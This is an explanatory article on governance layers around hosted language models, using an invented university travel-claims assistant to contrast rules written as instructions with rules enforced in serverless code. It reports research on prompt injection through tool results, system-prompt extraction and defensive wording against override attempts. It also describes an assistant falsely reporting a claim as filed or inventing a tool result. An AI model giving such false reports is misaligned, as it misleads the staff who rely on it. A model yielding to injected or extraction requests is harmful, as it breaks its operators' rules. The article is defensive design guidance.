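# Governance and orchestration layers around hosted language models: how they work and how far they can be relied on

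## Hosted models, custom GPTs and the code around them

A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers. Customers use it through a finished product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive replies. They cannot inspect or alter the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. An organisation that wants the model to follow its own procedures therefore has to build a wrapper around it, consisting of written instructions, reference files, short programs, rules, filters and points at which a person must give approval.

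Wrappers combine text, such as instructions and reference files, with code. The text changes the model's input and therefore what it is likely to write. The code runs before or after the model and applies the same test to every input or output it checks. How far an organisation can rely on its wrapper depends largely on which rules are written as text and which as code.

### What the customer controls

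*A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides software built on language models into a model layer (data, architecture and training), an inference layer (the selection of each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) and an application layer. Customers of hosted models work almost entirely in the application layer, but providers open parts of the other two. Some sell fine-tuning, in which they train a copy of the model further on the customer's examples and keep it on their own machines. Most providers also expose a few settings that affect word selection.

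The customer's control begins with the input. For each reply, the model works from one body of text, which can include instructions, the conversation so far, file excerpts, tool descriptions and the user's latest message. Information outside that text can influence the reply only through what the model learned in training.

The customer also chooses the tools. A tool is an operation that outside code can carry out, such as a database search, and the wrapper tells the model its name, purpose and arguments. The model can only request the operation by writing a tool call, a structured request for other software to run the named operation with given arguments. A tool call has no effect until software acts on it, so the customer's third means of control is deciding whether code displays, discards, checks or executes the model's output.

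Control over the model's version depends on the product. A developer who uses an API can often request a dated version, or snapshot, by name. The builder of a custom GPT can recommend a model, but users may switch to another. If OpenAI withdraws a model, ChatGPT automatically substitutes a similar one. For example, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, while developers kept access through the API.

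### The parts of a custom GPT

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for a particular purpose without writing a program. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, and the standard date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026. Their parts reappear in the successor products.

The builder starts with instructions, which apply to every conversation and set out what the GPT should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. Knowledge files supply reference material. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* allows up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each, and advises putting rules and workflow guidance in the instructions rather than in these files. A university might upload its travel policy as a knowledge file and write "ask for a receipt before you submit a claim" in the instructions. Both are text for the model to read, not programs that can check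 a claim.

Capabilities are built-in tools that the builder can switch on, including web search, image generation and Code Interpreter, which runs calculations and analyses data. A GPT can also connect to outside systems through either apps or Actions, but not both at once. Apps connect to services, such as a shared drive, through accounts that users have linked. Actions connect to an external API that the builder defines in an OpenAPI document, a standard machine-readable description of an API's operations. Builders use Actions to bring in their own code. They also add a name, a description and a few sample prompts, mainly to help users find the GPT and get started.

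ChatGPT supplies everything else, and its terms limit what a builder can do. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, each conversation with a GPT started without saved memory or earlier chats, and builders could not read users' conversations with their GPTs. ChatGPT might ask the user to approve a request before sending information to an outside service, depending on the set-up and the type of action. An organisation that wants a record of what its GPT did has to keep much of that record itself, on the service that the Action calls.

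### Plugins and workspace agents

OpenAI is steering the makers of custom GPTs towards plugins. A plugin adds material to ordinary ChatGPT, whereas a GPT was a separate configured assistant. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists four possible components: skills, which hold instructions and workflow guidance; connected apps, which link outside accounts, information and operations; app templates, which an administrator configures for a workspace; and extensions, which add forms, interactive views and similar features. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Plugins*, lists the components as skills, MCP servers and optional interfaces. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections.

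The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore described the change in September 2026 as splitting a single container. A GPT held its prompt, knowledge, tools and integrations in one package. In a plugin, the skill describes how to work, the app provides data and operations, and ChatGPT handles the conversation, the model and the orchestration, which means choosing the next model or tool call and passing information between calls. An old GPT's instructions become a skill, but builders will often have to recreate custom Actions through supported connectors or MCP servers. An organisation that kept its rules in a program behind the Action is better placed than one that kept them in the GPT's settings, because it can leave the program unchanged and build a new connection to it.

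A custom GPT includes its instructions in every conversation, but ChatGPT uses an installed plugin only when the request seems relevant or the user selects it by name. A rule that exists only in a skill would therefore depend on ChatGPT using the plugin and on the model following the text, neither of which is certain. The access controls do not depend on either. OpenAI states that installing a plugin cannot bypass the permissions of the workspace or the connected service, and that a plugin cannot use an app to reach content outside what the connection allows. In Enterprise workspaces, members can use plugins by default, but they need an administrator's permission to upload plugins or create ones that use MCP servers.

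Workspace agents, the other successor, do more without a person present. OpenAI introduced them in April 2026 as an "evolution of GPTs", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. They run in the cloud on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and keep working while the user is offline. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes a workspace with files, code, tools and memory, which lets an agent carry information from one session to the next, as a custom GPT cannot. According to OpenAI's introductory guide, *Workspace agents*, an agent consists of a trigger, a process that may include skills, and the tools or systems it can connect to. A person or a schedule can start an agent, and agents can also take up requests in the messaging service Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* also lists API triggers, which let another program start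 an agent.

Such an agent may act with nobody watching, so its approval settings matter more than a GPT's. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, operations that write to another system need human approval by default. The agent's author can configure this behaviour, so the protection depends on how well the organisation controls who may author agents and change their settings.

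### Wrappers built on an API

GPTs work inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI directs anyone who wants an assistant in a website or another product to the API. Developers who use the API write the application that ChatGPT would otherwise have provided. The core of this application is a loop that sends the model an input and a list of tools, runs any tool call in the output, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the model produces a reply for the user.

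This takes more work, because the developer must also build the login, storage, approval screens and logs. But because the developer's code runs between every step, it can change the input before the model receives it, refuse to run a call and record each step in full.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, examined provider documentation as of 22 May 2026 and found that both Anthropic and OpenAI leave it to the application to authorise or refuse tool calls. The model outputs the call, and the customer's software executes it and returns the result. Neither company's API checks whether a given user may use a given tool for a given purpose. If the developer doesn't write that check, the only remaining barriers are in the system the tool connects to, such as a database that rejects the application's password.

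### Serverless functions

Many developers put these checks in serverless functions. A serverless function is a short program that a cloud provider starts when a request arrives and stops afterwards. It still runs on a server, but the developer does not rent or maintain one. A university that handles forty travel claims one day and none the next therefore does not have to keep a machine running for them. The function takes an input, returns a result and keeps no data between calls unless it writes to storage.

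A function is useful around a hosted model mostly because it is separate from the model. It has a web address, so a custom GPT's Action, an MCP server and a program built on an API can all call the same one. It can hold the password to the finance system, so the password never enters the model's input, where a user might get the model to repeat it. The rules are also in one place, so when the university raises a spending limit, a programmer changes a number in the function and every assistant that calls it applies the new limit.

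Developers often move planning into functions for a related reason. A language model can work out the steps of a travel claim from a written policy, but its answer may vary from day to day. If the steps depend on only a few facts, such as the amount and whether a receipt exists, a dozen lines of ordinary code can return the same steps for the same facts every time.

The rule must run outside the model, in code that the model's output cannot rewrite, but that code does not have to be a serverless function. A program on the university's own server would enforce the rule equally well. Code Interpreter runs real code but does not meet the requirement, because the model writes that code.

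### A travel-claims assistant

In an invented example of this division of labour, a university gives its staff an assistant for travel expenses. Every claim needs a receipt, and claims above £500 also need a manager's approval. Staff upload receipts through the university's expenses page, which stores each one under a number, and managers record their approvals in the same system.

The assistant has two operations, each a serverless function. planClaim takes the details of a proposed claim, looks up the receipt and any approval, and returns the remaining steps without changing anything. submitClaim files the claim in the finance system, which leads to a payment. The payment is a side effect, meaning a change outside the conversation, so later messages from the assistant can't undo it.

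Suppose a lecturer writes: "Please claim £640 for my conference hotel, receipt R-118." The message passes through the layers in this order.

1. The interface, whether ChatGPT or the university's own web page, establishes who the lecturer is and accepts the message.
2. If the wrapper has an input filter, a classifier or second model inspects the message and may stop it there.
3. The orchestration assembles the input: the instructions, relevant passages from the travel policy, descriptions of planClaim and submitClaim, the conversation so far and the new message.
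4. The hosted model produces its output. If all goes well, this is a tool call to planClaim with the amount 640 and the receipt number R-118.
5. Software outside the model reads the call and decides whether to run it. In a custom GPT this is ChatGPT, which may ask the lecturer to confirm. In a wrapper on an API it is the university's code, together with whatever permission rules the developers have written.
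6. The cloud provider starts planClaim, which finds the receipt, finds no approval, and returns "manager's approval required".
7. The orchestration adds that result to the input and calls the model a second time. The model now writes a reply to the lecturer, or another tool call.
8. An output filter, if there is one, inspects the reply before the lecturer reads it.

One message has led to at least two model calls, and each could have gone wrong. At step 4 the model might have output 460 instead of 640, or called submitClaim without first calling planClaim. At step 7 its reply to the lecturer might have included the false statement that the claim was on its way. Whether these errors do any harm depends on how the surrounding code handles them.

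### Guarantees and success rates

A wrapper guarantees a property if, under stated assumptions, the property holds whatever the model outputs. For example, "no claim without a receipt enters the finance system" is a guarantee if no possible model output can lead to a violation. A success rate is the share of cases in which the property holds for a particular population of users and a particular model with particular instructions. Testers can estimate this rate, but it may change if the users, the model or the wording of the instructions changes.

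The instruction "never submit a claim without a receipt" makes the model more likely, perhaps much more likely, to ask for a missing receipt, but nothing in the system stops it from submitting the claim anyway. If testers try 300 claims without receipts and the assistant submits none of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming independent trials). At that rate, a university whose staff attempt 200 such claims a year would pay two of them on average.

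The same rule inside submitClaim looks like this, in simplified form:

```
submitClaim(employee, amount, receiptNumber):
    if the store holds no receipt with this number for this employee:
        return "refused: no receipt"
    if amount > 500 and no manager has approved this claim:
        return "refused: approval needed"
    file the claim
    return "filed"
```

If the model calls submitClaim without a valid receipt number, the function returns a refusal and leaves the finance system unchanged. This happens regardless of what the lecturer and the model say in the conversation or which version of the model is running.

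The check depends on three assumptions. The function must be the assistant's only route to the finance system. The employee's identity must come from the login, since the model could supply any name. The receipt must come from a store that the model cannot write to. If a developer replaced the lookup with a true-or-false field, *hasReceipt*, for the model to fill in, the code would still look like a check, but the model's output would decide the answer. The university would again be relying on how often the model is right.

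Software developers have already faced this problem with the format of model outputs. Programs need data in a fixed layout, and at first developers simply asked for it in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe how contributors to LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building on language models, then wrote parsers to read the replies, and more parsers to retry or repair the replies that failed. The code grew from 80 lines to more than a thousand and still could not guarantee the right layout. With constrained decoding, software instead steers the model as it generates text, assigning the lowest probability to any next piece that would break the required layout, so that only conforming output can emerge. A core implementation took about 200 lines. Because this happens in the inference layer, customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to offer it and to have built it correctly. It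 also guarantees only the layout, so a correctly formatted expense claim could still list £460 for a hotel that cost £640.

The receipt check is similarly narrow. It keeps claims without receipts out of the finance system, but it does not establish that a receipt is genuine or ensure that valid claims get in. The model may never call submitClaim, or may tell the lecturer that it has filed a claim when it has not. Computer scientists would call keeping out claims without receipts a safety property (something bad never happens) and getting valid claims in a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A function that runs only when the model calls it can ensure safety but not liveness. The written instruction is still useful once the function is in place, because it makes the model more likely to ask for the receipt at the start, which spares the lecturer a refusal later.

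## Written instructions and reference files

A written instruction makes some replies more likely than others, and researchers have measured the size of this effect. They have tested situations that any travel-claims assistant will face, such as a user asking for something the instructions forbid, a long list of rules, or a conversation that runs for many turns. Reference files introduce further errors, because software has to find the right passage before the model can use it.

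### How instructions reach the model

For each reply, the orchestration assembles the model's input as one sequence of text, which markers divide into messages with different roles. The university's instructions go into a system message, the lecturer's words into a user message, and the output of planClaim into a tool message. The model generates its reply from the whole sequence, and no separate component checks the reply against the instructions.

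The roles matter only because providers train their models to respond to them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models of the time often gave a developer's system message no more weight than text from users or strangers. They proposed ranking system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. A model should still follow a lower-ranked message that is compatible with the higher ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales assistant answer in Spanish. If the lower message conflicts with a higher one, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

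They taught this order to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into messages of different rank and trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if the lower-ranked message were absent. Robustness was up to 63 per cent higher on the main tests than in a model trained the same way without these examples, and up to 34 per cent higher on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training. Stating the order in the system message, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

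Training cannot guarantee that a model will follow the intended order of priority, because it only adjusts probabilities. It makes the preferred reply more likely in situations that resemble the training examples, and nobody can list in advance every wording that users will try. Wallace and colleagues expected their own models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years later, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still gave the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing an order among sources. It also noted that no published training method went beyond three or four levels of priority. A university could easily need more to rank rules from the provider, the finance office, a department and the lecturer, as well as any text in a receipt.

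### Conflicting instructions

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether the system role alone decides which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory formatting rules that a program could check, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 test cases.

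The six models, all released in 2024, followed a single rule 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the rules conflicted, the system message prevailed in only 9.6 to 45.8 per cent of replies, depending on the model and averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised that rate for GPT-4o from 47.0 to 63.8 per cent on the shorter prompts. The models were also more likely to follow certain rules whichever message they came from. All six, for example, were more likely to follow a rule asking for lowercase than one asking for capitals, and a rule asking for at least ten sentences than one asking for fewer than five. Labelling the two rules and stating which one took priority helped more, but it worked about as well in the user message as in the system message, so the labels seem to have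 mattered more than which message they were in.

These conflicts were deliberately trivial. A model that shortens a blog post at the user's request does no harm, and some developers would want it to do so. But the experiment does show that putting a rule in the system message gave it little authority in 2024.

Newer models do far better, although the closest 2026 test uses different tasks and scoring, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, five times each. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. On average, models followed the system message in 84.6 per cent of cases where a user's request contradicted it. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.1, while one version of the open model Qwen 3 reached 60.4. The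 average fell to 69.6 per cent when the conflicting text arrived inside a tool result, a form of prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on those cases, while the same Qwen model ignored the conflicting text only 5.4 per cent of the time.

Averages also hide large differences between rules. Instructions to keep to a permitted topic were followed in 97.1 per cent of cases and bans on one named tool in 89.5 per cent, but bans on all tool calls in only 53.2 per cent. Wording also affected compliance. On the same set of direct requests to break a rule, compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version, which additionally prescribed an exact refusal, scored 85.0 per cent, partly because the model had to meet two requirements to pass.

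A builder can therefore gain a lot by choosing the model and wording carefully. But if lecturers pressed an assistant to waive the receipt rule 200 times a year, and it refused at GPT 5.4's average rate, it would still waive it three or four times.

### Many instructions at once

Models also tend to miss more instructions as the number of instructions grows. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a test called IFScale, which asks for a business report containing a list of 10 to 500 exact words. A program then counts how many appear. The researchers ran 20 models five times at each list length. With 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, stayed close to perfect up to 100 to 250 words and then declined, while weaker models dropped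 words even when the lists were short. Most errors were omissions, and the disadvantage of appearing late in the list was greatest when the list held 150 to 200 words.

That ceiling has since risen. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a re-run from about May 2026 in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT 5.5 stayed at 99 per cent up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Arize concludes that developers can now write much longer instructions. The company sells monitoring tools for AI systems and has not published the work as a formal paper, but its results for three of the original models came close to the 2025 figures, which lends the comparison some credibility.

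Word lists are a poor guide to that, because most business rules require more than the presence of a word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 1 to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds that included exact paragraph counts, banned letters and limits on word length. A reply passed only if it satisfied every rule. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell below a 50 per cent pass rate at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. As the number of rules grew, compliance fell fastest for those that a model has to track throughout the text, such as a sentence count.

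The two results for GPT-5.5 are compatible. Arize counted the share of words included, and 99 per cent of 5,000 leaves 50 missing. Vasileva counted replies without a single failure. She also found that failures of different rules were almost independent of one another, so their probabilities roughly multiply. If a model keeps each of *n* rules with probability *p*, it keeps all of them with probability

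P(all kept) = pⁿ

If a model follows each of ten rules 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten about 60 per cent of the time. With eighty rules at 99 per cent each, it will follow them all about 45 per cent of the time. Asking the model to plan its answer first made no difference in Vasileva's tests. Self-correction and taking the best of five attempts each let the model handle only one or two more rules before compliance collapsed.

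Eliav (2026) found a similar limit with longer lists in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10 to 160 rules about length, wording and layout. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed them all, whether the rules came as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table. At 160 rules, moving them from the system message to the user message helped two models, hurt two and left one unchanged.

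*AGENTIF* (2025) collected realistic instructions for software agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. The best model at the time followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions completely, according to *Instruction Capacity*, a review of this research by Kutomanov (2026). A university that pastes its whole expenses procedure into the instructions should expect the assistant to follow most of the rules in most conversations, but can't rely on it to follow all of them in any particular one.

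### Long conversations

Staff rarely supply every detail of a claim in their first message. A lecturer may ask about a hotel, mention two turns later that the stay included a weekend, and add at the end that a colleague shared the room. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this pattern by cutting complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a short program or a database query, into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. To rule out the rewording as the cause of any drop in performance, they also gave models all the pieces in a single message.

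The 15 models averaged about 90 per cent when they received the full instruction at once and 65 per cent when it arrived in pieces, though the paper's abstract gives a larger average drop of 39 per cent. The decline appeared even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task widened greatly. Models tended to propose a full solution early, guessing at missing details, and then build on that solution after the user had contradicted it.

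Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a lack of capability, and report that a method aimed at this gap recovers much of the loss. If they are right, better clarification could fix more of the problem than a stronger model would. Laban and Hayashi also simplified by simulating users, but they think real conversations would go worse, because the simulated ones always ended with the user having provided all the necessary information.

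Models may also follow a rule less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov's review describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to follow constraints taken from real conversations over 50 turns. Accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38 per cent when several applied at once. A model did the scoring, so these figures are less certain than a program's count. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test covered by the same review, repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. A developer who uses an API can add such a reminder to each request, but the builder of a custom GPT doesn't control how ChatGPT arranges the input.

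### How software searches reference files

Software usually includes the full instructions in the model's input, but a set of policy documents may be too long or too expensive to include every time. The software therefore extracts the documents' text in advance and splits it into passages, often a few paragraphs long and with some overlap. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for texts that have similar meanings.

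When the lecturer asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of every passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Many systems combine this score with a keyword search. The software inserts the highest-ranking passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers call the whole procedure retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's help page on GPTs does not explain how ChatGPT splits or ranks a custom GPT's knowledge files. Developers who build their own retrieval can choose the passage length, ranking method and number of passages.

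Suppose the university's policy allows £150 a night for hotels, but a later paragraph allows £190 in London. A lecturer asks about a London hotel and the assistant answers "£150". At least three faults could have produced that reply.

The search may have missed the right passage. The general limit and the London exception are in different passages, and only the first may have ranked high enough to reach the model. The search can also miss a passage because staff and the policy use different words, such as "Airbnb" and "private lettings", or because a table row was split from its headings. The model has no way to detect what the search left out, and a partial answer may read as smoothly as a complete one.

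Or the search may have returned an old passage. If the files include last year's policy, when the London limit was still £150, its sentence on London hotels will be almost identical to the current one and score almost the same, because the score measures similarity in meaning and doesn't reflect whether the policy is still in force. The simplest remedy is to delete outdated files. A developer can also store an effective date with each passage and have ordinary code exclude the expired ones. An uploaded file is only a copy, so someone must replace it whenever the finance office changes the original.

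Finally, the model may have received the correct passage and misread it, for example by taking the figure from the wrong line or overlooking the exception. This is more likely with long inputs. Kutomanov's review cites NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant sentence share no wording. At 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 11 of 13 models were less than half as accurate as they were on short inputs. Newer models did better in Eliav's second experiment, which asked about single facts in a generated encyclopaedia of 8,780 invented entries. Recall stayed close to perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. In 5,760 questions about facts that the text did not contain, no model invented an answer. Near their limits the models mostly refused to answer, which a university would much prefer to a false figure. But looking up one unambiguous fact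 is easier than applying a general rule with its exceptions.

A developer can avoid the first fault by inserting the whole current travel policy every time. At perhaps twenty pages, it is far shorter than the lengths at which Eliav saw recall decline. For larger collections, the wrapper should record which passages it inserted for each reply. Without that record, the finance office can see that "£150" was wrong but cannot tell whether to change the search, remove a file or try another model.

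### Why secrets do not belong in instructions or files

The builder's instructions are in the model's input throughout the conversation, so they stay private only if the model never repeats them. Wallace and colleagues reported in 2024 that users could easily get models to disclose their system messages, even when those messages forbade it. Later training has reduced the risk without removing it. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed rules against disclosing information in 82.0 per cent of conflicts between system and user messages, and GPT 5.4 did so in 95.5 per cent. But a user can keep trying, and the organisation cannot take back information once it is disclosed. If each attempt had an independent 4.5 per cent chance of success, twenty attempts would give about a 60 per cent chance of at least one disclosure.

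Reference files are even harder to keep private, because the model is supposed to quote from them. If the builder tells the model to use a document but not reveal it, the model has to judge how much it can disclose, a limit the builder probably hasn't defined precisely either. This applies to custom GPTs, plugins and assistants built on an API, since they all put this material into the model's input as text.

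Builders should therefore include only what they would be willing to show every user. Passwords and access keys belong in the serverless function's protected settings, and personal records belong in a system that checks who is asking. Confidential business rules should also be kept out of the instructions. If the instructions say that the finance office does not examine claims under £25, the whole staff may eventually find out. Users who see the instructions can also learn which rules exist only as text.

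### Which travel-claims rules can remain text

A builder can sort the rules by asking what would happen if the model ignored each one once.

| Rule | Where it belongs | Result of one lapse if the rule were only text |
|---|---|---|
| Write politely and in plain English | Instructions | The lecturer reads a clumsy reply |
| Explain why a claim needs approval | Instructions and policy file | The lecturer has to ask again |
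| Ask for the receipt number early | Instructions, with the check in submitClaim | The lecturer meets a refusal later |
| Pay no claim without a receipt | submitClaim | The university pays an unsupported claim |
| Require approval above £500 | submitClaim | The university pays an unapproved claim |
| Show staff only their own claims | The function that looks up claims | A colleague's private details leak |

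A wrong explanation can cost money even though it changes no record. A lecturer who reads that London hotels have a £190 limit may rely on that figure when booking. For figures like this, planClaim can return the current limit from the finance system, and the instructions can require the model to quote that result instead of the policy file. The model may still copy the number wrongly, but the answer no longer depends on the search finding the right paragraph.

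The hardest rule to place is "never tell a lecturer that a claim has been filed unless submitClaim returned 'filed'". submitClaim cannot enforce this rule, because it concerns only the wording of a reply. But a lecturer who believes a false confirmation may miss the deadline. The university can keep the instruction and also have submitClaim email its own confirmation, so that staff can check the model's reply against a message the model did not write.

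## Calling a serverless function and constraining its inputs

The checks in submitClaim run only if a request reaches the function. Before that, the model has to output a tool call with usable arguments, and the platform has to send it. Afterwards, the platform has to add the result to the model's input, and the model has to use it. Any of these steps can fail, and the function's code can detect only some of the failures.

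### From a sentence to a web request

An Action's OpenAPI document gives ChatGPT four things, according to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*: the server to call, the operations available there, the parameters each operation accepts and an identifier for each operation. In shortened form, the entry for submitClaim might look like this:

```yaml
/claims:
  post:
    operationId: submitClaim
    description: Files a travel claim. Needs a stored receipt.
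    requestBody:
      required: true
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            required: [amount, receiptNumber]
            properties:
              amount:
                type: number
                description: Total in pounds, as printed on the receipt
              receiptNumber:
                type: string
                description: Number from the expenses page, such as R-118
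```

ChatGPT needs the path and the method to build the request ("post" marks a request that may change something). The model relies on the identifier, the descriptions and the parameter types. The lecturer's request for £640 then takes this route:

1. ChatGPT adds the description of the operations to the model's input.
2. The model generates a tool call that names submitClaim and gives the arguments as text: `{"amount": 640, "receiptNumber": "R-118"}`.
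3. ChatGPT turns the call into a web request, attaches the login details and sends it to the function's address. Depending on a flag in the OpenAPI document, it may first ask the lecturer to confirm.
4. The cloud provider starts the function, which runs its checks and returns a short text, such as `{"status": "filed", "reference": "C-2041"}`.
5. ChatGPT adds this text to the model's input, and the model writes its reply.

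The model's only evidence that a claim went through is the text that comes back at step 5.

Developers who use the API go through the same cycle, but their own application does ChatGPT's part. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the API inserts function descriptions into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on. Long descriptions therefore use up input space and cost money on every request. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. A reply may contain zero, one or several calls, each with an identifier that lets the application match results to calls.

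The entry for submitClaim has no field for the employee because the employee's identity comes from the login. Actions can use no authentication, an API key or OAuth. The university needs OAuth, in which each user signs in to the outside service. An API key identifies only the GPT, so the function could not distinguish one lecturer's requests from another's.

Other fields can be removed too. Brigham Young University's guide *Creating OpenAPI Schemas for custom GPTs* recommends fixing a value in the schema if it never varies and listing the permitted values if there are only a few. OpenAI gives API developers similar advice, with the example of a refund function that takes no arguments because the application already has the order number. If the expenses page stores the amount with each receipt, submitClaim needs only the receipt number, so the model can no longer miscopy £640 as £460.

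### The limits of an Action call

OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* give a 45-second limit for the whole round trip, including time spent on the network, in the function and in any system the function calls. A developer in the forum thread *GPT Actions Issues / Wish List* found this far too short for a service that called a language model. The developer also had trouble tracing failed calls because the GPT builder provided no log of what the GPT had sent.

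Requests and responses must each stay under 100,000 characters and can contain only text. An Action therefore cannot carry a photograph of a receipt, which is one reason for staff to upload receipts elsewhere and give the assistant a number. An operation's description can have at most 300 characters and a parameter's at most 700, which leaves little room for policy.

A server can return code 429 when it is receiving too many requests, and it returns 500 when it has an internal fault. After a certain number of either error within a short time (OpenAI doesn't say how many), ChatGPT sends fewer requests to the Action for a while. Developers should therefore keep code 500 for real faults. If submitClaim returned it for every missing receipt, many incomplete claims in a short time could slow down the valid ones.

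These limits apply to Actions, and the connection that replaces an Action in a plugin will have its own limits. But some timeout is unavoidable in any call over a network, and it causes the same problems in plugins and API applications.

### Slow starts, lost state and duplicate claims

If no copy of submitClaim is running when a request arrives, the cloud provider has to prepare one and load the program before the rules can run. This delay, called a "cold start", typically takes between a fraction of a second and several seconds, and it counts toward the 45 seconds. A university with few claims will have cold starts often, because providers shut down idle copies. Most providers will keep a copy running for a fee.

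A provider may also run several copies of the function at once and stop any of them after a reply. If a programmer keeps the list of claimed receipts in an ordinary variable, the list will seem to last during testing, when one copy handles every request. In real use, two requests for the same receipt may reach different copies, each with its own empty list, and both will pay. Anything a later call needs has to go into a database.

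Timeouts can cause double payments even when the data is safe. Suppose the finance system takes 50 seconds to file the £640 claim, but ChatGPT stops waiting after 45. The claim goes through, but the model receives an error instead of "filed". The model may call submitClaim again, or the lecturer may ask it to, and the university pays £1,280 for one hotel stay. The error doesn't show whether the claim was filed, since it would look the same if the request had never arrived or the function had crashed halfway.

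OpenAI's notes contain no rule for retries after a timeout, so a developer should assume that any request may arrive twice. The model can also produce duplicate calls. OpenAI warns that the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 nano sometimes writes several calls to the same tool in one reply. A setting limits the model to one call per reply, but it doesn't prevent a second call in the next reply.

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Looking up a receipt is idempotent and filing a claim is not. Developers can make it so with an idempotency key, a label for one intended operation. The function stores the key and, if the same key arrives again, returns the stored result without filing anything. After the receipt and approval checks, submitClaim would continue like this:

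```
key = employee + receiptNumber
add (key, amount, "pending") to the claims table, unless key is there
if key was already there:
    if the stored amount differs from amount:
        return "refused: receipt already claimed for another amount"
    return the stored status
file the claim in the finance system under this key
change the stored status to "filed"
return "filed"
```

The function builds the key from the login and the receipt number. If the model wrote the key, it might write a new one on the second attempt, which would remove the protection. Many web services expect the key in a request header, but Actions do not support custom headers, so this is another reason to build the key in the function.

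The second line has to be an indivisible database operation. If the function looked for the key and then added it in a separate step, two simultaneous requests could both find nothing and both file the claim. A crash is harder to handle, because if the function stops after filing the claim but before changing the status, the table will say "pending" although the payment is on its way. A repeated request then correctly files nothing, but the status still needs correcting. A scheduled program can check whether the finance system has a claim under that key and update the table.

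With these pieces in place, no sequence of tool calls can make the university pay twice under one key. The university can still pay twice for one hotel stay if a lecturer uploads the same receipt twice, because each upload gets its own receipt number and so its own key. Detecting this requires comparing the receipts themselves. The function will also reject the second part of a claim if a lecturer claims one receipt in two parts. If the university allows split claims, its expenses page should issue a number for each claim, and the function should use that number as the key.

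The stored status can also be used to work around the 45-second limit. submitClaim can record the claim, return "pending" immediately and leave the slow filing to a background program. The assistant then needs another operation, such as checkClaim, to find out later whether the claim went through.

### Four ways a call can fail

A function call can fail because no request is sent, the arguments are wrong, the model ignores the result, or the model invents a result without making a call. The function's log is enough to tell most of these cases apart, but the conversation alone often is not.

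| Failure | Function's log | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No call | No request | The assistant reports that it cannot act, or just keeps talking |
| Wrong arguments | A request with wrong values | Often nothing unusual |
| Result ignored | A correct request and result | A reply that contradicts the result or lacks it |
| Result invented | No request | A plausible result |

The evidence on custom GPTs comes mainly from individual developers on OpenAI's forum. Their reports suggest that three of the four failures happen in practice, but don't show how often.

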